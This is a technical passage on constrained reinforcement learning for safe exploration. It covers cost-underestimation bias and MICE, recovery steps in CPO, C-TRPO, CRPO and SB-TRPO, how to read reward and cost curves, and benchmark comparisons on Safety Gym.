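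Larger batches don't correct an error that always goes in the same direction. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that learned cost values have this kind of error. The learner can estimate a policy's current cost directly from recorded episodes, but its updates also use cost advantages, which rely on a network's predictions of future cost. If these predictions are too low in dangerous states, actions that lead there look harmless, and the surrogate underestimates the cost of the next policy.

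A learner tends to underestimate cost when it picks the action with the lowest estimated cost and its estimates are noisy. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and the network's estimate for each is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 0.8 in three cases out of four and 1.2 in the fourth, so it averages 0.9, which is 10% too low even though each estimate is correct on average. The network learns the value of a state partly from its own estimate for the next state, so the error can spread to earlier states.

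CPO and the PID Lagrangian method don't take an explicit minimum, but when the cost is above the limit, they shift the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost, which has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues adapt the argument from TD3, a method for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the same mechanism makes rewards look too high. The argument assumes that the network doesn't already overestimate, on average, the cost of the actions that a correct update would favour.

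To test for the bias, Gao and colleagues compared the network's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low for both methods in several tasks. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show what causes it, because a network that lags behind a policy whose cost is rising would also underestimate that cost.

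Their correction, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It then adds an extra cost to states that resemble them:

c_I(s) = √( Σ_i ξ / (D_i² + ξ) )

Here D_i is the distance from s to its i-th nearest stored state, and the sum covers the ten nearest. MICE measures these distances after compressing the states with a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between them. The constant ξ is 0.001, so a stored state at distance 0 adds 1 to the sum, while one at distance 0.1 adds only 0.09. The extra cost therefore affects only states very close to past violations.

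MICE rescales the extra cost c_I and trains the cost network on c + βc_I. The weight β rises when the network's estimate is below the discounted cost measured along recent episodes and falls when the estimate is above it. This resembles CPO's cost shaping, except that c_I comes from a memory of past violations instead of a prediction of future ones.

The theory adds little practical assurance. MICE's worst-case bound on the next policy's cost is CPO's bound minus the expected discounted total of βc_I. CPO's margin was 140 in the earlier calculation, so this total would have to be very large to make the bound useful. Gao and colleagues also prove that the corrected cost values converge to the true ones, but for a small problem with a table entry for each state and action. The proof relies on multiplying β by γ^n at the n-th update. With γ = 0.99, this factor is below 1% by the 500th update,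 so the correction fades even if the network still underestimates the cost.

Gao and colleagues added MICE to CPO and to the PID Lagrangian method, then tested them on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and six seeds. MICE reduced violations compared with the original methods and earned similar or higher reward. In the speed-limit tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The error in the cost estimates also moved close to zero. The size of the improvement is hard to state because the results are learning curves without summary numbers. Individual runs may also have exceeded the limit even where the average did not.

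An ablation of MICE replaced its extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3. A constant raises the cost of safe and dangerous states equally, so it doesn't steer the policy toward the safe ones. Another remedy, borrowed from TD3, trains two cost networks and uses the higher estimate. In two navigation tasks, it reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and MICE was better at staying within the limit.

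MICE needs examples of unsafe states in its memory before it can steer the policy away from such states. Where visiting them would be too damaging, as in autonomous driving, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data.

### Recovery steps that ignore reward

When the estimated cost exceeds the limit, CPO first checks whether a single update can bring it back. In the notation of the section on trust-region methods, m is the slack, which is now negative, b is the gradient of the cost surrogate, H is the Fisher matrix and w = bᵀH⁻¹b. According to the linear approximation, the trust region allows the cost to fall by at most √(2δw). If the excess −m is no larger than this, the ordinary update still has a solution, and CPO chooses the one with the most reward. If the excess is larger, CPO takes a recovery step:

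y = −√(2δ/w) H⁻¹b

This step leads to the point in the trust region with the lowest predicted cost. As with any CPO update, a line search follows.

Achiam and colleagues justify the choice by what happens as the feasible part of the trust region shrinks to nothing. The plane of the cost limit cuts a cap off the ellipsoidal trust region, and only the policies in this cap are feasible. As the policy's cost rises further above the limit, the plane moves outwards and the cap shrinks, until the plane touches the ellipsoid at a single point. The ordinary update must then go to that point, which has the lowest predicted cost in the trust region, whatever the reward gradient.

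The formulas for CPO's ordinary step, (1/ρ)H⁻¹(g − λb), give the same answer. As −m approaches √(2δw), ρ grows without bound, so the reward term g/ρ vanishes. The ratio λ/ρ approaches −m/w, and the step becomes (m/w)H⁻¹b, which equals the recovery step when −m = √(2δw). The update therefore changes smoothly when CPO switches to recovery.

In the one-state example with δ = 0.01, a policy at p = 0.40 needs two recovery steps, which take it to 0.331 and then 0.264. The limit is then close enough for an ordinary update to take p to exactly 0.25. The learner has to run the policies at 0.40, 0.331 and 0.264 to collect data, which adds about 0.245 to the cost regret.

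The recovery step has the lowest predicted cost of any step within the trust region, and the method has no multiplier that could lag behind. This makes it a reasonable choice when every batch from an infeasible policy does harm. Near the limit, though, reward updates resume as soon as the policy appears able to satisfy the constraint, so the next unlucky batch can push it over again. Achiam and colleagues used the step only in tasks with one constraint. With several, lowering one cost may raise another.

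### Waiting before reward updates resume

C-TRPO uses the same recovery step but adds hysteresis, so recovery starts when the estimated cost exceeds d and ends only when it has fallen to a chosen fraction of d. Milosevic and colleagues set this fraction to 0.8 in all their experiments, which corresponds to p = 0.20 in the one-state example.

This rule is particularly important for C-TRPO because its trust region shrinks with the slack. A policy that returns to p = 0.249 has a slack of only 0.001, so it can make almost no move that raises the cost. Milosevic and colleagues found that runs that started from an infeasible policy could get stuck at the limit for this reason. They also note that estimates of C-TRPO's divergence tend to be more reliable when the policy has some slack.

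Hysteresis also makes false acceptance rarer. During recovery, reward updates resume only when a batch's average cost is at most 0.20. For a policy with p = 0.30, fewer than 2% of 100-step batches meet this condition, compared with 16% for a threshold of 0.25. The stricter threshold applies only during recovery, so a policy that crosses the limit during reward updates is still tested against 0.25.

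The rule reduces reward while recovery continues. Starting from p = 0.40, the recovery steps lower p to 0.331, 0.264, 0.202 and 0.145. The third step ends just above the threshold, so the learner takes another full-sized step and ends well below it. CPO reached the optimum of 0.25 after three updates. With a cost limit of zero, hysteresis has no effect because 0.8 times zero is zero.

Milosevic and colleagues report ablation evidence that both hysteresis and the modified trust region reduce violations. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so hysteresis can't explain all of C-TRPO's advantage, but it is easy to add to any solver with separate recovery steps.

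### Switching between reward and cost

Xu, Liang and Lan's CRPO (2021) works entirely by switching between reward and cost updates. As Wagner and colleagues describe it, CRPO improves reward when the estimated cost is acceptable and lowers cost when it isn't. It therefore needs neither a multiplier nor a feasible starting policy. But unlike CPO's ordinary update, CRPO's reward updates ignore cost, so nothing slows the policy as it approaches the limit.

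In the one-state example with steps of 0.1, a policy at p = 0.20 alternates between 0.30 and 0.20. Half the iterates violate the limit, and the cost regret after 1,000 updates is 25. Smaller steps reduce the excess but also slow recovery from a large violation.

PCRPO, a 2024 method by Gu and colleagues, aims to reduce this oscillation. It switches more gradually between raising reward and lowering cost, and it has a mode that averages the update directions for the two. If the angle between these directions exceeds 90°, it first removes from each the part that works against the other.

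For example, let the reward direction be (1, 0) and the cost-lowering direction be (−3, 4). Their plain average is (−1, 2), and a small step along it lowers the reward because its first component is negative. Removing from each direction the part that conflicts with the other gives (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 4), which average to (0.32, 2.24). A small step in this direction raises the reward and lowers the cost.

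This works only if the policy can improve both reward and cost at once. In the one-state example, the two directions are exact opposites, so removing the conflict cancels both and a combined update doesn't change p. A policy at p = 0.30 can return to the limit only through updates that lower the cost and ignore the reward.

Wagner and colleagues argue that CRPO and PCRPO focus almost entirely on reducing cost, at the expense of the task, when violations are frequent or hard to eliminate. They could not include either method in their experiments because no public code was available, so their results don't test this criticism.

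### How recovery can lose the reward

Cost-only updates have a further problem when the cost limit is zero. Wagner and colleagues demonstrate it with a small deterministic problem structured like the warehouse robot example in the section on trust-region methods. The robot enters an aisle with probability q and, if it enters, drives fast with probability z. Entering earns a reward of 1, and driving fast incurs a cost of 1. Without discounting, the expected reward is q and the expected cost is qz. The best zero-cost policy always enters the aisle and never drives fast.

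CPO doesn't find this policy if it starts with both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. In the form of the KL divergence that Wagner and colleagues use, reducing either probability to zero would make the divergence infinite. The cost therefore always stays above zero, and every update is a recovery step that makes qz as small as the trust region allows. Such a step never raises q, because keeping q the same and making the same change to z would give a lower cost and use less of the trust region. The reward therefore never exceeds its starting value.

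With very small steps, the odds of entering, q/(1 − q), multiplied by the probability of driving slowly, 1 − z, stay constant, and this determines the final policy. If q and z both start at 0.5, the product is 0.5, so q approaches 1/3 as z approaches zero, and the robot ends up with no cost and a third of the available reward. If z starts at 0.9 instead, q falls to 1/11. The recovery steps make the robot less likely to enter the aisle while it is still driving dangerously there, and once it has learned to drive slowly, no update makes it more likely to enter again.

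The trap depends on the limit being zero. With any positive limit, the robot's cost would eventually fall below the limit, and reward updates would raise q again.

### Asking for part of the possible reduction

SB-TRPO, which Wagner and colleagues first posted in December 2025, avoids separate recovery steps. At each update it finds the lowest cost within the trust region, c*_k, and requires only a fraction β of the possible reduction:

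maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β(J_c(π_k) − c*_k) and K(π) ≤ δ

K is the average KL divergence from the current policy. The policy with cost c*_k always meets the requirement, so the problem always has a solution. Setting β to 1 gives CPO with a zero limit, including its recovery steps, except that ties go to the policy with more reward. A smaller β leaves part of the trust region available for improving reward.

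For the warehouse robot at q = z = 0.5, with δ = 0.01 and the usual quadratic approximation, a recovery step changes q to 0.45 and z to 0.40. With β = 0.75, the SB-TRPO update changes them to about 0.51 and 0.38. The robot enters the aisle slightly more often and achieves the required cost reduction by driving more slowly inside it.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, for a finite problem and exact updates, the cost return converges to the lowest achievable value from any starting policy. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best value among policies with that cost. The proof mixes policies through their occupancy measures. Suppose the run approached a policy with the lowest cost but less than the best reward. Mixing in a fraction β of a nearby policy with equally low cost and more reward would meet the required cost reduction and increase the reward, so the run could not converge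 to the original policy. With β = 1, the update must have the lowest cost in the trust region, which rules out this mixture. The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

The practical version approximates this update by combining two steps of full trust-region size. One, Δ_r, gives the largest predicted increase in reward, and the other, Δ_c, is CPO's recovery step. The combined step is

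(1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c

where μ is the smallest weight that achieves the required reduction in predicted cost. A second theorem covers sufficiently small steps along this direction with exact gradients. Unless the cost gradient is zero, the cost falls. The reward doesn't fall if β is below 1 and the recovery step is at an angle of at most 90° to the reward gradient.

The warehouse robot initially fails the condition for reward because the recovery step makes it enter the aisle less often. With β = 0.75, the practical update lowers q from 0.50 to about 0.47, while the exact update does not lower it. Once z falls to roughly 0.1, the combined step starts to raise q. The practical update therefore loses some reward early but can still escape the trap.

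### SB-TRPO in Safety Gymnasium

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on the hardest versions of five navigation tasks and on two speed-limit tasks. They trained each method for 20 million steps with five seeds, using β = 0.75 for SB-TRPO and a cost limit of zero for the ten other methods. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, then the average reward. TRPO-Lagrangian combines TRPO's steps with an adjusted multiplier.

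| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 81%, 13 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.43 | 77%, −1.6 | 78%, −0.65 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.53 | 93%, −1.4 | 89%, −0.21 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 2.4 | 86%, −1.5 | 79%, 0.11 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 2.1 | 82%, −0.89 | 75%, 0.29 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 60%, 160 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 49 | 99%, −3.8 | 33%, 21 |

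SB-TRPO improved on CPO most clearly in Car Circle, where it was equally safe and earned almost eight times as much reward. Videos showed the CPO robot moving back and forth near the centre instead of circling. The two methods did about equally well in Hopper Velocity, so cost-only recovery doesn't always ruin task performance. In Car Push and both Goal tasks, SB-TRPO earned more reward but had a violation in 29% to 34% of episodes, compared with 7% to 18% for CPO. If every violation is a catastrophe, neither policy is acceptable, but CPO's does less damage. P3O beat SB-TRPO in Swimmer Velocity, earning a reward of 110 with an average cost of 0.22, compared with 49 and 0.87 for SB-TRPO.

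The update directions support Wagner and colleagues' explanation. In Car Circle, most CPO and C-TRPO updates were at an angle of about 90° or more to the reward gradient, as expected from long periods of recovery. Most SB-TRPO updates were at 60° to 70°.

Wagner and colleagues also report rewards for the runs with a cost limit of 15, mentioned earlier, counting violating episodes as zero. By this measure, CPO's reward in Car Circle rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11. A positive limit evidently let both methods return to the task, as the warehouse example suggests it should. But the share of episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 54% for CPO and from 97% to 69% for C-TRPO.

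Raising the fraction β from 0.6 to 0.9 increased safety and reduced reward, along a nearly straight line. The right value also depends on how the learner estimates advantages. The main experiments used observed returns without a learned cost network, which avoids the bias that MICE corrects. With learned networks and the same β, the share of violation-free episodes in Point Goal dropped from 68% to 51%, but reward was higher. Raising β to 0.8 brought the share back to 69%. Underestimated costs could explain the drop, but Wagner and colleagues didn't measure the bias.

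SB-TRPO doesn't directly support a chosen positive cost limit, because each update is designed to lower the cost further. In the one-state example, it would drive p towards zero even though the limit allows 0.25. It suits tasks where the cost should be as low as possible, but not those that allow a set amount of energy use or wear.

It also doesn't keep policies safe during training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place where violations do no harm. The theorem allows any starting cost, and estimation errors can undo progress. In Car Circle, some policies with almost no cost later became infeasible again for a time, because the update doesn't measure how close a policy is to the unsafe region. On real equipment, the learner would have to run each of those policies to collect the next batch.

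## Recording and reading the reward and cost curves

Most evidence about whether a run stayed within its cost limit comes from its reward and cost curves. These are easy to misread because averaging over updates, episodes or repeated runs lets low costs offset high ones.

### What to record

The reward and cost curves should be plotted one above the other with the same horizontal axis, so that readers can see whether cost rose when reward jumped. The axis should show environment steps rather than updates, because over 10 million steps a method with batches of 10,000 steps makes 1,000 updates, while one with batches of 50,000 makes only 200. The cost plot also needs a line at the limit and a separate curve for each seed (a repeat of the training run with different random numbers).

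The costs should come from the episodes the learner ran while training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) recommends measuring safety during training over all of the learner's experience, not just over separate test episodes, which are often run with the policy's randomness switched off.

Five numbers summarise each run. Suppose a run has a limit of 25 and ten iterates with costs of 10, 18, 24, 40, 30, 26, 24, 25, 23 and 24. Besides its final reward, the engineer would report:

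| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Final cost | 24 |
| Share of infeasible iterates | 30% |
| Largest violation | 15 |
| Cost regret | 15 + 5 + 1 = 21 |

Cost regret, the sum of the iterates' excesses over the limit, should be reported with the batch size because it depends on the number of updates. If every iterate exceeds the limit by 5 for 10 million steps, a run with 1,000 updates has a cost regret of 5,000 and a run with 200 updates has a cost regret of 1,000, although the same number of episodes broke the limit by the same amount. Multiplying each excess by the number of episodes in its batch removes the difference. With 1,000-step episodes, both runs then have a cost regret of 50,000.

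Noise also inflates cost regret. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20 and each batch contains 20 episodes, the estimated cost has a standard error of about 4.5. A policy that stays exactly at the limit has no true regret, but about half its batches give estimates above the limit. This adds 1.8 per update on average, or about 1,800 over 1,000 updates. A policy that stays at a cost of 15 would have a measured regret of only about 20. Methods that keep a margin therefore score better than methods that stay at the limit, even if neither ever produces an infeasible policy. In a simulator, the engineer can save every iterate and rerun it later with more episodes. Running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the bias to a tenth. Noise also inflates the largest violation, since it is the maximum of many noisy estimates.

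### The cost rate over all of training

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, and proposed a simpler measure to go with it. The cost rate is

ρ = (sum of all costs during training) / (total number of environment steps)

If training episodes last T steps on average, their average cost is within the limit d when the cost rate ρ satisfies ρT ≤ d. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the cost rate must be at most 0.025. The ten-iterate run above has a cost rate of 0.0244 if its batches are equally large, so its average cost is within the limit even though three of its iterates were infeasible.

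Unlike cost regret, the cost rate includes costs below the limit. Ray and colleagues argue that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk, wherever the limit is set. This argument is good when the costs are collisions, since each one does damage, but weaker when the cost is electricity use within a monthly allowance, where only the excess matters.

Dividing total cost by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths easier to compare, but a long run can dilute early harm. Suppose the cost rate is 0.1 for the first million steps and 0.01 afterwards. The overall rate is 0.055 after two million steps and 0.019 after ten million. The run goes from failing the check to passing it just by continuing, even though it still incurred 100,000 units of cost in the first million steps.

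The cost rate also can't detect oscillation, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. In the one-state example, dual descent and CPO with noisy batches both have a cost rate close to 0.25 over 1,000 updates, but dual descent's cost regret is about 190 and CPO's is about 5.5. Both measures use the same data, so reporting both requires no extra data collection.

### Common shapes and their causes

If the cost rises to the limit and stays there while reward levels off, the solver is probably working as intended, because the best policy usually reaches the limit when reward and cost conflict. Some batches will still come out above the limit. With a standard error of 4.5, readings between 16 and 34 are compatible with a true cost of 25.

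An oscillating cost curve stays above the limit for several consecutive iterates and then below it for the next several, whereas independent sampling errors don't form such runs. For a Lagrangian method, also plotting the multiplier λ helps identify the cause. A peak in λ about a quarter of a cycle after the peak in cost points to the lag that PID control corrects, while jumps between extremes at every update suggest that the step size is too large.

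A late spike in cost often accompanies a jump in reward, as when the simulated ant learned to run. A spike without a change in reward probably has another cause, such as a cost network that has started to underestimate. Averaging over seeds can hide both kinds of spike. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and ten seeds each have a cost of 20, except for ten updates at 60 when the robot learns to run. If these updates don't overlap between seeds, the average never rises above (9 × 20 + 60)/10 = 24, even though every run exceeded the limit by 35.

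A cost far below the limit with weak reward suggests that the solver is too cautious. The barrier or penalty may be too strong, or the multiplier may have started too high and still be falling. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic and colleagues found this pattern with P3O, which had the lowest cost regret of the methods they compared but gave up reward by staying well within the limit. Low cost regret alone is therefore not enough to recommend a solver, since a robot that never moves may have no cost regret. If an unconstrained run has an equally low cost, however, the limit doesn't bind, and the weak reward must have another cause.

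Reward can also stay flat for a long time while the cost is above the limit. Solvers with separate recovery steps don't optimize reward during this phase, so a flat curve doesn't mean the task is too hard to learn. The engineer can check for this by recording the type of each update. The angle between each update and the reward gradient, which Wagner and colleagues measured for CPO and C-TRPO, gives similar information. If most updates are recovery steps and the cost has stopped falling, more training is unlikely to help.

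### Averages that conceal violations

A run with costs of 20, 30, 20 and 30 has the same mean cost and cost rate as a run with costs of 25, 25, 25 and 25. But against a limit of 25, the first has a cost regret of 10 and the second has none. Averaging across seeds can also hide violations. Two seeds that end at 10 and 40 have an average final cost of 25, but an engineer who deploys the second policy gets one that exceeds the limit by 15.

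Smoothing has the same effect within a single run. If a plot averages over 20 epochs (rounds of data collection and updating), and 19 have a cost of 20 while one has a cost of 100, the smoothed value is 24. The curve stays below the limit of 25, but the true cost regret is 75. Wagner and colleagues report costs averaged over the past 50 episodes and collect 20,000 steps per epoch. With 1,000-step episodes, each value averages over at least three different policies. This is reasonable for judging the final policy, which is their purpose, but it would blur a violation that lasted one update. Plotting the unsmoothed curve faintly behind the smoothed one avoids the problem.

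A low cost per episode can also result from short episodes. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 on 5% of its steps but falls over after 400 steps, its episode cost is 20. Once it learns to stay upright for 1,000 steps, the same behaviour gives an episode cost of 50. The engineer can tell shorter episodes from safer behaviour by plotting average episode length next to the cost.

### Plotting the quantity that the solver limits

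The plotted cost may not be the cost that the solver constrains. Suppose a policy incurs one unit of cost every 40 steps. Over a 1,000-step episode, the total is 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is about 2.5, because the rate of 0.025 per step is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If an engineer intends a limit of 25 for the episode total but the solver applies it to the discounted total, the solver will allow about ten times the intended cost.

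Discounting also makes the timing of costs matter. The discounted total is about 22 if all 25 units fall in the first 25 steps, but about 0.001 if they fall in the last 25. A discounted limit therefore barely restricts what a robot does late in a long episode, and a plot of the discounted cost would not reveal high costs there.

Papers often switch between the two quantities without comment. Ray and colleagues define their constraint on the undiscounted episode total, so it matches the plots. *Embedding Safety into RL* defines both the constraint and cost regret with discounted returns multiplied by 1 − γ, which makes them per-step averages. With a cost of about 1 per unsafe step, such an average can't exceed about 1. The paper reports final costs of about 25, so its experimental figures must be episode totals. Anyone reimplementing the method from the formulas alone could easily set the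 limit on the wrong scale.

A curve may also show a shaped cost instead of the true cost, as most of the CPO paper's curves do. Comparing such a curve with another method's true cost would make the shaped run look less safe than it is. The simplest remedy is to record the raw cost of every step, so that the engineer can later calculate discounted, undiscounted and shaped totals.

### Combining seeds and tasks

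Training runs vary widely, so papers usually combine results from several seeds on several tasks. Many now use the interquartile mean (IQM), which *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as the mean of the values between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Because the IQM excludes the extremes, a single lucky run can't dominate it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends showing the uncertainty of the interquartile mean (IQM) with a stratified bootstrap interval. The procedure draws N runs at random with replacement from each task's N runs, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, then calculates the IQM of the draws pooled across tasks. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of IQMs, and the middle 95% of it forms the interval. Drawing separately within each task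 keeps every task equally represented.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the intervals on an algorithm with 200 runs. They repeatedly picked a few of these runs and counted how often the resulting interval contained the value computed from all 200. The intervals worked well with as few as ten runs per task but were too narrow with three. They are less useful for the mean of a single task with few runs, because so few results represent the true distribution poorly.

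*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which four types of confidence interval, each computed from ten runs of a standard algorithm on a small test problem, missed the mean of a 250-run sample. In this example, bootstrap intervals became accurate at about 20 runs, and estimating average performance well took about 30.

The interquartile mean (IQM) is a better summary for reward than for cost, because the high costs it drops are the ones that matter for safety. Suppose five seeds end with costs of 15, 18, 20, 22 and 60, and the limit is 25. The IQM is 20, which is within the limit, but the ordinary mean is 27. A bootstrap interval for the mean runs from about 17 to 44, so we can't tell from these seeds whether the true mean is within the limit. About a third of the bootstrap resamples leave out the run with a cost of 60, which is the only one that violates the limit.

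Pooling tasks can hide more violations. With eight tasks and five seeds, the interquartile mean (IQM) drops the ten highest of 40 costs. A method could exceed the limit by any amount in every run of two tasks and still have a feasible IQM. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic and colleagues include C3PO among the feasible methods in their pooled comparison, although its average final cost was 53.4 in one task and 37.9 in another, against a limit of 25. Costs should therefore be reported separately for each task, along with the number of seeds that exceeded the limit.

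Five seeds support only modest claims about safety. If all five runs end feasible, the true share of infeasible runs could still be as high as 45%, because a method with that failure rate produces five feasible runs about 5% of the time. Ten feasible runs lower this upper bound to 26%, and 59 lower it to just under 5%. Bootstrapping doesn't solve this problem, because the resampled means never exceed the worst cost in the data. Five seeds can still reveal a large difference between two methods, and a single infeasible run is enough to prove that a method sometimes fails.

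An uneven interval can also mislead when a paper prints it with a single ± value. *Embedding Safety into RL* gives the final cost of one Lagrangian method on the humanoid as 12.7, with an interval that extends 7.6 below and 31.0 above. The later C3PO paper prints the same result as 12.7 ± 31.0. This uses the upper distance for both sides, so the printed range includes negative costs, which are impossible. The original interval runs from about 5 to 44. The average is half the cost limit, but the upper end of the interval is far above the limit.

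### Ranking methods when some are infeasible

Ranking by reward alone favours methods that break the limit. In the one-state example, always choosing "fast" earns 1, while the best feasible policy earns 0.25. A comparison therefore needs a rule for infeasible results, preferably one that the engineer sets before seeing them.

Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it. Between two policies that meet the limit and have equal training time, one dominates if it is better on one measure, reward or cost rate, and at least as good on the other. Some pairs therefore remain unranked, such as a policy with a reward of 20 and a cost rate of 0.020 and another with a reward of 18 and a cost rate of 0.012.

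To compare methods over many tasks, they calculate each run's violation as max(0, J_c − d) and divide it by the violation of an unconstrained method on the same task. The average should be zero, within noise. Setting negative values to zero before averaging prevents cautious seeds from offsetting unsafe ones. The seeds that ended at 10 and 40, for example, have an average violation of 7.5 before the division, but would average zero if negative values were kept.

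The C3PO paper uses a simpler rule. A method is admissible in a task if its average final cost is below the limit, and the admissible method with the highest reward wins. This makes small differences decisive. The rule excludes CPO from the ant task for an average cost of 25.1 against a limit of 25, but admits the Lagrangian method on the humanoid despite its wide interval. *Embedding Safety into RL* labels methods more carefully, as "probably safe" or "probably unsafe", and then orders each group by reward. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the cost interval to be below the limit, but with five seeds this might exclude nearly every method whose average cost is close to the limit.

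Under a cost limit of zero, almost every method would be ruled out on the harder tasks, so Wagner and colleagues set minimum standards for both reward and safety. A method can win on reward only if at least half its episodes have no violation, which is lenient for a setting where any violation counts as a catastrophe. It can win on safety only if its reward is positive, which excludes robots that are safe because they do nothing useful.

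Their reward measure counts any episode with a violation as zero, which penalizes violations only when rewards are positive. In Point Push, this adjustment raised CPO's average reward from −1.6 to −1.2 because it replaced negative rewards with zero. Requiring a positive reward keeps this flaw from determining the ranking.

All of these admissibility tests apply only to the policy at the end of training. For training on real equipment, the rule should also cap the share of infeasible iterates or the largest violation. Any rule should admit or exclude a method as a whole. If the engineer discarded infeasible seeds and averaged the rest, a method that failed in four runs out of five would still be ranked, based only on the fifth.

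## What the benchmark comparisons show

In simulated tasks with a speed limit, published comparisons show no clear loss of final reward from staying within the cost limit throughout training, even though doing so keeps the learner from trying many high-reward policies. In navigation tasks, results for the same method vary too much between papers to settle whether there is a loss. Milosevic and colleagues claim that meeting the limit early in training raises the final reward, but experiments that change one setting at a time don't support this.

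### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

Most of the evidence comes from two suites of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI released the first, *Safety Gym*, in 2019 as a way to measure progress towards learners that respect constraints while they train. The release post gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. According to Packt Hub, the suite has 18 main tasks and nine more for checking task performance separately from safety.

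Its successor, Safety Gymnasium, has navigation tasks and speed-limit tasks. In a navigation task, the robot earns reward for actions such as reaching targets or pressing buttons, and incurs a cost in unsafe states. The task names combine a robot with a job, so in PointGoal a simple point robot goes to a series of targets, and in CarButton a small car presses buttons.

In a speed-limit task, a robot earns reward for the distance it covers and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a set speed. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit as 3.21 metres per second for HalfCheetah, a running robot with one front and one back leg, and 2.62 for the four-legged Ant. The usual cost limit of 25 lets a robot exceed the speed limit on up to 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

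Using that allowance adds very little reward. HalfCheetah's reward at each step is its forward speed minus a small penalty for large actions. Running at exactly 3.21 metres per second for a whole episode would earn 3,210 before the penalty and incur no cost. Running 25 of those steps at 7 metres per second would use up the allowance and add only about 95, or 3%. A policy can therefore stay far below the cost limit and still earn nearly the highest feasible reward.

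In the C3PO paper, PPO without a constraint earned a reward of 6,583 on HalfCheetah and incurred a cost of 976. A policy that obeys the speed limit has to give up about half of that reward. The open question is whether a learner loses any more by obeying the limit from the start of training.

### Ten algorithms on eight tasks

The first comparison on Safety Gym, by Ray and colleagues, showed the limits of CPO. *CSPO* cites it as evidence that simpler gradient methods can match or outperform trust-region methods. Achiam, lead author of the CPO paper, was one of the comparison's three authors and next worked on PID Lagrangian methods with Stooke and Abbeel.

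Results from newer implementations are more mixed. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on four navigation and four speed-limit tasks. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table shows six of the ten algorithms on four of the tasks. Each cell gives the final reward, final cost and cost regret.

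| Method | Ant | Humanoid | PointGoal | RacecarCircle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 3,099 / 18.8 / 244 | 5,513 / 12.2 / 186 | 20.9 / 29.6 / 2,460 | 30.3 / 21.7 / 1,466 |
| CPO | 3,107 / 25.1 / 1,324 | 5,570 / 16.2 / 117 | 20.4 / 28.2 / 2,532 | 29.8 / 23.1 / 2,247 |
| P3O | 3,122 / 21.2 / 11 | 5,492 / 4.2 / 0 | 5.7 / 17.1 / 1,215 | 0.9 / 13.1 / 1,368 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3,002 / 20.8 / 2,774 | 5,327 / 22.0 / 1,110 | 18.5 / 28.4 / 4,095 | 34.6 / 20.6 / 4,890 |
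| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,211 / 28.9 / 1,768 | 5,815 / 12.7 / 1,299 | 9.4 / 22.5 / 5,136 | 30.9 / 31.7 / 6,322 |
| PID Lagrangian | 3,205 / 26.2 / 1,417 | 5,877 / 20.3 / 914 | 6.1 / 21.8 / 2,234 | 8.1 / 33.3 / 2,574 |

Whether CPO or a plain Lagrangian method is safer depends on when violations matter. CPO had lower cost regret than both TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian in all eight tasks, but at the end of training its average cost was within the limit in only three tasks, compared with seven for TRPO-Lagrangian. An engineer who trains in a simulator and deploys the final policy would have reason to prefer TRPO-Lagrangian, while one who trains on real equipment would prefer CPO.

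C-TRPO's barrier reduced violations mainly in the speed-limit tasks. On Ant, its cost regret was 82% lower than CPO's, with almost the same reward. Its regret was also 91% lower on HalfCheetah and 70% lower on Hopper. On Humanoid, CPO had slightly more reward and less regret, but the intervals overlap widely. In the navigation tasks, C-TRPO's regret was 35% lower on RacecarCircle but within 4% of CPO's on the other three. One likely reason for the small differences is that the barrier works only while the policy is within the cost limit. Once a policy exceeds the limit, both methods take the same recovery steps, which aim only to reduce cost. On CarButton, C-TRPO's average cost was still above the limit at the end, at 36.8.

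Measurement noise may account for part of the gap of about 1,100 in cost regret on Ant, because CPO ended almost exactly at the limit and C-TRPO well below it. If each update used 20,000 steps, a run had 500 updates. With the noise level assumed in the section on reward and cost curves, a policy that stayed exactly at the limit would record a cost regret of about 900 over those updates without any true violation. The actual noise on Ant may be smaller, but not all of the gap is evidence of unsafe policies.

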